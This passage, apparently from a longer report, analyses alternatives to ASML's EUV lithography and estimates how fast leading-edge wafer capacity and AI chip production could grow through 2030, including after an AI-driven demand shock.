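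Shorter wavelengths also increase the random variation in how many photons reach each spot. At about 6.5 nm, each photon carries twice as much energy as an EUV photon, so the same dose contains half as many. A patch of 2 by 2 nm at 30 mJ/cm² would receive about 40 photons instead of 82, and the typical variation would rise from 11 percent to 16. Doubling the dose would bring the variation back down but slow the machine. X-rays can also damage the transistors underneath.

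If everything works, Substrate would avoid the EUV ceiling almost entirely, because it would need neither ASML nor Zeiss. But it would have to develop a complete chipmaking process as well as a scanner. Patel and colleagues allow two years to finish that process, one for customers to design chips and one to raise production. Counting from late 2025, Substrate would complete these steps by the end of 2029, which they call the absolute best case.

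### Drawing with electrons

Electron-beam machines draw the pattern straight onto the wafer without a mask, and they can already draw finer lines than EUV can print. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* explains that they are slow because they draw point by point. Chipmakers therefore use them mainly for making masks and for research.

More beams help, but not nearly enough. Even a modern multi-beam mask writer takes at least eight hours to draw one mask. The pattern on a mask covers 104 by 132 millimetres, or 137 square centimetres, while a wafer has 707. At the same speed, one layer on one wafer would take about 41 hours:

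**230 wafers per hour × 41 hours per wafer ≈ 9,500 machines**

Matching one 3800E at its specified speed would take that many mask writers. A faster resist would reduce the number but bring back some of the random variation. Stronger beams are not an easy solution either, because electrons repel one another and blur the pattern.

Companies are still developing electron-beam machines. Multibeam sold a system with several electron columns to a Taiwanese university in 2026. A Russian project claims that its design will expose a wafer in five minutes, but it has built only the electron source, and the full prototype is up to three years away, according to TechRadar's *Russia's new lithograph could arrive already behind the rest of the world*. Even at five minutes per wafer, it would take 19 machines to match one 3800E. Electron beams could still help in a takeoff by making small batches of new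 chip designs without masks.

### China's EUV machine

In December 2025, Reuters reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV scanner in early 2025. Former ASML engineers built it by reverse-engineering ASML's machines, using parts from old ASML equipment and some from Nikon and Canon. The prototype, which fills nearly a whole factory floor, had produced EUV light but no working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

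James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, reports that the prototype had still produced no chips by August 2026 and puts China's output of domestic DUV machines at about five a year. In October, Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source. The company claims that 90 percent of the parts are Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that mass production is three to five years away.

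With a 15-watt light source, a scanner could expose about 13 wafers an hour at a dose of 30 mJ/cm². ASML's 250-watt 3400C lights each wafer for 16.5 seconds at that dose, so a 15-watt machine would need 275 seconds, plus the same 10 seconds of overhead. This assumes mirrors as good as Zeiss's. If each mirror reflected 65 percent of the light instead of 70, eleven reflections would cut the light reaching the wafer by more than half, and the machine would expose only six wafers an hour.

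The prototype's main weakness is its mirrors. Reuters' sources said it lags behind ASML's machines largely because the team can't get optics like those from Zeiss. The supply of optics therefore limits China as it does ASML, and China's supplier is still learning to make them.

Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suggests that China's announcements of progress may be meant to persuade the United States to relax its export controls. He says a Chinese DUV scanner caused excitement a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Jeff Koch of SemiAnalysis, who used to be an engineer at ASML, told Reuters that a Chinese EUV machine is certainly feasible and that the only question is when.

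### The candidates at EUV's pace

If each candidate needed as long as EUV did from a similar stage, volume production would begin in these years:

| Candidate | Stage reached | Similar stage of EUV | Volume production at EUV's pace | Developer's own target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canon's nanoimprint | On sale from 2023, still in trials | Pre-production scanner | 2032 | Already on sale |
| Substrate's X-rays | Test exposures by 2025 | First prototype, or first machines shipped | 2038 to 2043 | First finished chip designs in 2028 |
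| China's EUV scanner | Prototype making light in 2025 | First prototype, or first machines shipped | 2038 to 2043 | Working chips in 2028, or more likely 2030 |

ASML's 1,000-watt source is a better comparison for xLight than High-NA is. That source needs at least five years to get from proof of concept in 2026 to a product. At that pace, a laser that works in 2028 would reach fabs in 2033 or later. High-NA went from its first installation to production in about two years, but newcomers can't expect to match that because ASML could reuse so much of its existing technology.

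Low and colleagues use ASML's history in a similar way to estimate that Chinese EUV machines will reach large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s. China's 2028 target doesn't necessarily contradict this, because it refers to the first working chips. China could move faster than ASML did because it has experienced engineers, secondhand parts and plenty of state money. Small-scale production therefore seems possible in the early 2030s, but a fleet large enough to affect the world's supply of AI chips would take longer.

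### What advanced AI could shorten

AI could save the most time on work that engineers do between experiments. It could design optics and electron beams, search for tougher template materials, trace defects to their causes and adjust a light source while it runs. It could also help China's engineers work out how ASML's parts fit together. With enough AI systems doing research, a company could pursue many designs at once instead of committing to one.

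How much this helps depends on how quickly each idea can be tested. Nanoimprint looks promising here because one cell stamps 1,000 wafers in 40 hours, so a team could find out within two days whether a new template lasts for 1,000 wafers. Showing that it lasts for 100,000 would take one cell more than five months. Experiments with EUV mirrors are much slower because each mirror takes months to make.

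Some tests also need finished chips. Suppose a new machine needs ten rounds of changes that engineers can check only by making finished chips. At three months per round, this takes two and a half years, even if AI plans each round in an afternoon. Building and installing the first production machines could add 16 months at the pace of Zeiss and ASML. On these assumptions, getting from a pre-production scanner to volume production would take about four years, compared with nine for EUV. Development could be faster, because engineers can check many changes on a single layer within days, or slower if the design has to change completely.

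The new machine would then need its own factories and trained workers. ASML sold 18 EUV machines in 2018 and didn't sell more than 50 in a year until 2023. If a rival started production in 2031 and also sold 18 in its first year, that would be about a sixth of the 110 low-NA machines ASML may build in 2028.

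## Putting the steps together: how fast leading-edge capacity can grow

Rival machines are unlikely to add much capacity before the early 2030s, so growth until then depends mainly on ASML's EUV scanners. Published estimates of how much AI hardware those scanners allow differ widely. The two most recent estimates for 2030 are 200 and 25 gigawatts of chips a year.

### Four published estimates

The oldest of the four is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). The paper assumes that a scanner exposes 160 wafers an hour, runs 84 percent of the time and makes 20 passes per wafer, which comes to about 59,000 finished wafers a year per scanner. It counts about 150 scanners worldwide and supposes that half of them make AI chips. It gives the total as about 2 million wafers a year, but 75 × 59,000 is 4.4 million.

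The error matters because the authors checked their answer against actual world production of about 2 million 5 nm wafers, and the close match gave them more confidence in both figures. The corrected answer no longer matches. The scanner speed they used is probably too high, since it is close to ASML's specification. All EUV scanners together performed 52 million wafer exposures in 2022, so half the scanners could have made only 1.3 million wafers with 20 EUV layers each.

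Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also guessed how far production of AI wafers could grow in 15 years, starting from about 20,000 a year for Nvidia. They gave a 90 percent chance of reaching 200,000 a year and a 50 percent chance of reaching 2 million, if AI needed that many. The four largest designers of AI chips used roughly 400,000 wafers in 2025. If TSMC makes 150,000 3 nm wafers a month in 2026, AI is taking about 1.1 million wafers that year at 3 nm alone. AI's use of wafers grew this quickly mainly because it took them from phones and PCs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had noted that such a shift could multiply Nvidia's production about a hundredfold, but they gave the possibility too little weight in their odds.

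Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) starts with wafers instead of scanners. TSMC's capacity grew 8 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, while its capital spending grew 15 percent a year. Epoch AI calculated that spending growth of 50 percent a year would raise capacity growth to 27 percent, and projected that leading-edge wafer capacity would grow 5 to 20 percent a year. It assumed that data center GPUs would get about a fifth of those wafers. On that basis, it expected enough chips by 2030 to devote 100 million H100-equivalents to training, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. If TSMC used all its capacity at 5 nm and below for AI, the total could be about ten times higher.

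Wafer output has probably grown faster than that. Epoch AI put TSMC's capacity at 5 nm and 3 nm at 2.2 million wafers a year in early 2024. For the year to August 2025, Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates world output at 3.2 to 3.5 million, about 90 percent of it from TSMC. That would be a rise of 30 to 40 percent for TSMC in about a year, though the two estimates use different methods and the true figure could be lower.

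Patel starts with the 250 to 300 scanners that existed in early 2026 and adds 70 that year and 80 the next, with annual additions rising to 100 in 2030. This gives about 700 scanners by the end of the decade. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, they could make 200 gigawatts of chips a year if all of them made AI chips, which Patel says they won't. He was checking whether Sam Altman of OpenAI could get the gigawatt a week he wants by 2030, which would take about a quarter of that capacity.

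Enverus's forecast is much lower. According to Haubert's summary, AI chip production in its base case rises from 1.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 25 gigawatts in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35.

### Why two estimates differ eightfold

Some of the gap exists only because 200 gigawatts is a ceiling and 25 gigawatts is a forecast. The ceiling is calculated with AI using every EUV pass, and the forecast with AI using about 30 percent of them. Adjusting for that difference alone lowers the 200 gigawatts to 60.

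A factor of 2.4 remains. Enverus's public figures don't include the size of the fleet or the number of passes per gigawatt, so the rest of the table is only one plausible way to divide it up:

| Factor | Patel's ceiling | Enverus's forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of passes | 100% | 30% | 3.3 |
| Scanners at work during 2030 | 700 | about 600, if it leaves out those still arriving | 1.2 |
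| Passes per scanner | 590,000 | 410,000, if it uses the average of 2022 | 1.4 |
| Passes per gigawatt | 2 million | 2.9 million, to account for the rest | 1.4 |

The second row corrects a real, if small, flaw in Patel's sum. A scanner that ships in late 2030 can't make chips that year.

The number of AI chips sold suggests that something in the usual calculation is too optimistic. That may explain why the last row seems inconsistent with the count from Rubin's specifications, which gave 1.2 to 2 million passes per gigawatt, well below 2.9 million.

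### How many gigawatts the industry makes now

The AI chips sold by the start of 2026 had the computing power of 15 million H100s and needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that pace, the latest year's chips account for about 60 percent of all the computing power sold to date, or about 9 million H100-equivalents in 2025. If the pace holds, sales in 2026 would be about 23 million.

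The chips already sold need about two thirds of a kilowatt per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 2026 chips would need 15 gigawatts, or 12 if they are a quarter more efficient. I use 13 gigawatts below.

The scanner formula gives a higher number. If roughly 300 scanners make 590,000 passes each, a quarter of those passes go to AI chips, and each gigawatt takes 2 million passes, the scanners could make 22 gigawatts of AI chips. At 1.2 million passes per gigawatt, they could make 37 gigawatts.

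Part of the difference comes from delay, because many of the chips sold in 2026 went through the scanners in 2025, when there were fewer of them and AI used a smaller share of their capacity. Fabs also use some scanner passes for tests and research. Enverus's share covers an entire "AI ecosystem", which may include a lot of silicon outside the AI racks.

On the other hand, 13 gigawatts may be too low. Patel expected the United States alone to add about 20 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of AI computing ends up there. But data centers can open before their chips arrive, and some of that capacity may not be for AI.

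Because the level is so uncertain, it's safer to take the starting point from chip sales and use the scanners only to estimate growth. An error in the number of passes per gigawatt then cancels out, as long as the number is off by the same factor every year.

Given this starting point, Enverus's estimate for 2030 looks too low and Patel's looks too high. Going from 13 gigawatts to Enverus's 25 takes growth of only 18 percent a year. The number of scanners alone should grow faster than that, and Enverus also expects AI's share of them to rise. If Patel's method overstates 2030 by as much as it overstates 2026, his 700 scanners could support about 120 gigawatts, even if AI got all of them.

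### Rebuilding the fleet

ASML had delivered about 305 low-NA production scanners by the end of 2025. Rounding that to 300 and adding planned shipments gives the fleet sizes in the table below. Nobody has announced plans for 2029 and 2030, so the table shows two possibilities for those years.

| End of year | Shipped | Fleet | Growth | Shipped, if growth of 30% continues | Fleet | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
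| 2025 | | 300 | | | 300 | |
| 2026 | 65 | 365 | 22% | 65 | 365 | 22% |
| 2027 | 85 | 450 | 23% | 85 | 450 | 23% |
| 2028 | 110 | 560 | 24% | 110 | 560 | 24% |
| 2029 | 110 | 670 | 20% | 143 | 703 | 26% |
| 2030 | 110 | 780 | 16% | 186 | 889 | 26% |

Both totals for 2030 are above Patel's 700, because ASML has raised its plans since he made his estimate.

The fleet still grows more slowly than shipments, because each year's machines add to all the earlier ones. For it to grow by 30 percent in 2027, ASML would have to ship 110 machines that year instead of 85. If shipments kept growing by 30 percent a year, the fleet's growth would eventually approach 30 percent too, but it would be only 26 percent in 2030.

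### From scanners to wafers

Four adjustments turn the number of scanners into leading-edge wafer capacity.

New machines are faster than old ones. The mix of models suggests that scanners delivered by the end of 2025 have an average specified speed of about 165 wafers per hour. The average for new machines should be about 216 in 2026, 238 in 2027 and 260 in 2028. Fabs don't reach these speeds, but the ratios between them are still useful. Weighted by speed, the fleet grows by 28 percent in 2026, 32 percent in 2027 and 34 percent in 2028. If shipments then stay at 110 a year, growth falls to 25 percent in 2029 and 20 percent in 2030.

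Installing a scanner takes about half a year, so if ASML delivers scanners evenly through the year, the average number at work in a given year is roughly the total delivered by the end of the previous year. Production in 2030 therefore depends on the 670 or 703 scanners delivered by the end of 2029. Whether the fleet reaches 780 or 889 by the end of 2030 makes little difference to that year's production.

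Retirements should matter less. Even if fabs scrapped all 54 scanners sold up to 2019, they would lose 8 percent of the machines in use in 2030 but less than 6 percent of the capacity, since the oldest models are the slowest.

The last adjustment is for the number of EUV passes per wafer, which is rising in both logic and DRAM. If it rises by 4 percent a year, the fleet can perform 30 percent more passes each year but finish only 25 percent more wafers.

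### Low, central and high cases

The scenarios cover the four years from 2026 to 2030. They assume that memory, packaging, clean rooms and the other fab equipment keep up with the scanners, so they show how much production the scanners allow, and real production could be lower. In the low case, ASML ships 80 scanners a year from 2027. In the central case, shipments reach 110 a year in 2028 and stay there, and in the high case they keep growing by 30 percent a year.

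The last column assumes that toolmaking expands as fast as seems physically possible. As in the earlier example, every supplier doubles its output each year from 2029, so ASML ships 220 machines that year and 440 the next. Growth this fast is very unlikely without a takeoff.

| Yearly change, 2026 to 2030 | Low | Central | High | Fastest toolmaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners at work | 19% | 22% | 24% | 27% |
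| Passes per scanner | 3% | 6% | 8% | 8% |
| EUV passes per wafer | 5% | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| AI's share of passes, start and end | 25% to 30% | 25% to 50% | 25% to 75% | 25% to 75% |
| Power of the chips from one wafer | 0% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Computing per gigawatt | 20% | 26% | 38% | 38% |

The central figure for computing per gigawatt follows the long-run trend in Epoch AI's 2024 analysis, in which the energy efficiency of chips doubles every three years. The high figure is about what Nvidia achieved in 4-bit computing between Blackwell and Rubin, if those two generations are two years apart. The other rates in the lower half of the table are guesses.

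Multiplying the rates together (and dividing by the growth in passes per wafer) gives the results:

| Result | Low | Central | High | Fastest toolmaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in leading-edge wafer capacity, per year | 17% | 24% | 31% | 34% |
| Growth in gigawatts of AI chips, per year | 22% | 55% | 90% | 95% |
| Growth in computing sold, per year | 47% | 96% | 162% | 169% |
| Gigawatts made in 2030, from 13 in 2026 | 29 | 76 | 170 | 187 |
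| Growth in computing once AI's share stops rising | 40% | 65% | 99% | 105% |

The cases differ much less in wafer capacity than in computing power. Wafer capacity grows by 17 to 34 percent a year under any reasonable assumption about what ASML does. Most of the spread in gigawatts comes from AI's share of lithography passes, which depends on how much phone and PC makers will pay and how TSMC allocates its wafers.

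In the central case, the computing power sold doubles about every 12 months, compared with every nine months now. Growth has slowed before. Epoch AI estimates that it was roughly sixfold in 2023 and sees some evidence of a further slowdown since, though the slowdown isn't statistically significant and may just reflect a lull between chip generations. When AI's share stops rising, the central-case doubling time lengthens to about 17 months.

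Altman's 52 gigawatts a year would be more than two thirds of the 76 gigawatts of AI chips made in 2030 in the central case. Patel thinks OpenAI will have access to about a quarter of the Blackwell GPUs deployed in 2026, and the same share of 2030 production would be 19 gigawatts. Elon Musk wants to put 100 gigawatts a year into space by 2028 or 2029, which is more than the whole industry makes in 2030 in the central case.

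The fastest case hardly differs from the high case by 2030, because few of the extra scanners are working by then. As more of them start working, the total number in use would grow by 56 percent in 2031 and 72 percent in 2032. With the high case's other gains, computing sold would grow 2.5 times in 2031 without AI taking any more wafers from other users.

### Common errors

Increasing a year's shipments raises capacity by a smaller percentage, because the new machines join an existing fleet. Doubling the 85 machines planned for 2027 would make the fleet only 19 percent larger at the end of that year than it would otherwise be.

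Using specified throughput produces much bigger errors. If each of the 670 scanners at work in 2030 made the 1.8 million passes that the 3800E's specification implies, they would make 1.2 billion in total. At Patel's figure of 2 million passes per gigawatt, that would be enough for 600 gigawatts of chips. The calculation also treats every old scanner as if it were new.

People also extrapolate AI's recent growth without asking where the wafers came from. In the central case, AI's rising share of wafers adds 19 percent a year to the supply of AI chips, then adds nothing once the share stops rising. *Chip Manufacturing Constraints as a Structural Barrier to Orbital Compute* makes a related mistake by treating AI's 12 percent share of 3 to 5 nm wafers and its 60 percent share of 3 nm wafers as a single trend.

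Gigawatts are also a poor measure of computing, because chips differ in efficiency. Epoch AI's 100 million H100-equivalents would draw 170 gigawatts if they were actual H100s, at 1.7 kilowatts each including overhead, but about 43 gigawatts if they were as efficient as Epoch AI expected chips to be in 2030. A forecast in gigawatts and one in H100-equivalents can therefore look four times further apart than they are.

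### What could arrive after a demand shock

The car chip shortage shows how slowly chipmakers can respond to a sudden rise in demand. Carmakers cancelled chip orders in 2020, and then sales recovered sooner than they expected. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite estimates that carmakers lost production of about 11 million vehicles and $210 billion in revenue to the shortage in 2021. Cars use only about a tenth of the world's chips, mostly older kinds, yet supply still hadn't fully caught up three years later. In late 2022 some chipmaking tools had lead times of 24 to 30 months.

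Suppose a takeoff begins at the start of 2027 and AI developers will pay almost any price for chips. How much more hardware could they get than in the central case?

| Year after the shock | Extra scanners at work | AI chips made that year, compared with the central case |
|---|---|---|
| First (2027) | none | about 1.2 times |
| Third (2029) | about 4% | a little over 2 times |
| Fifth (2031) | 2% to 56% | 2 to 3 times |

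**In the first year**, no extra scanners arrive. Epoch AI estimates that chipmaking equipment takes 12 to 18 months to deliver, and that it takes about two years before an upgraded fab is producing well. Fabs could get perhaps 5 percent more from their existing scanners by installing software upgrades, which ASML says take little machine time. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites an industry analysis in which AI raised equipment throughput by 3 to 5 percent in selected uses.

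AI chips could also use the remaining 3 nm wafers. SemiAnalysis expected them to use 86 percent of those wafers in 2027, so taking the rest would increase their 3 nm supply by only 16 percent. Together these changes could raise production by about 27 percent, but the first extra chips would ship after about four months, so the gain over the whole year would be just under a fifth. Packaging and HBM could limit the gain further, since AI chips were already using over 90 percent of both in 2025. Chips made on 7 nm could add a little more.

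**By the third year**, taking wafers from other users could have a much larger effect. In the central case, AI has about 42 percent of EUV passes in 2029. Raising that share to 85 percent would double the number of AI chips, and packaging and memory makers would have had time to expand. Phones, PCs and ordinary servers would get about a quarter of the passes they would otherwise have had. Extra scanners would add at most about 4 percent.

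**By the fifth year**, the extra scanners begin to matter, but only if suppliers can expand very fast. The number of scanners at work in 2031 is only about 2 percent higher if every supplier doubles its investment at the end of 2026, but 56 percent higher if output doubles every year from 2029. The extra scanners also need fabs to house them. Epoch AI puts the lead time for a new leading-edge fab at four to five years, so fabs that companies decide to build at the start of the takeoff would open around the fifth year.

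Better chip designs could help sooner than more scanners. Once engineers finish a new design, it needs new masks and then about four months in the fab and in packaging. AI could speed up much of the work before the fab. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys have reported calculating mask patterns 40 to 60 times faster in particular workflows. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that this gets a design to the fab sooner, though it doesn't make the scanners or the fab faster. In the central case, the computing power from each AI wafer rises by 32 percent a year. If AI raised that to 75 percent, the third year's chips would provide 2.3 times as much computing power as in the central case, from the same number of wafers.

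Even with these limits, hardware would keep growing during a takeoff. At the end of 2026 the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 38 million H100s. In the central case, which assumes no shock, that more than doubles to 83 million by the end of 2027. The first-year response to a shock would bring it to about 91 million, or a tenth more.

By the same calculation, the world reaches ten times the computing power of the end of 2026 in early 2030 in the central case. With the response in the table, it gets there around May 2029, assuming the second-year figure is halfway between those for the first and third. Nearly unlimited demand would therefore bring a tenfold increase in AI hardware forward by about nine months, unless AI also found ways to get much more computing out of each wafer.
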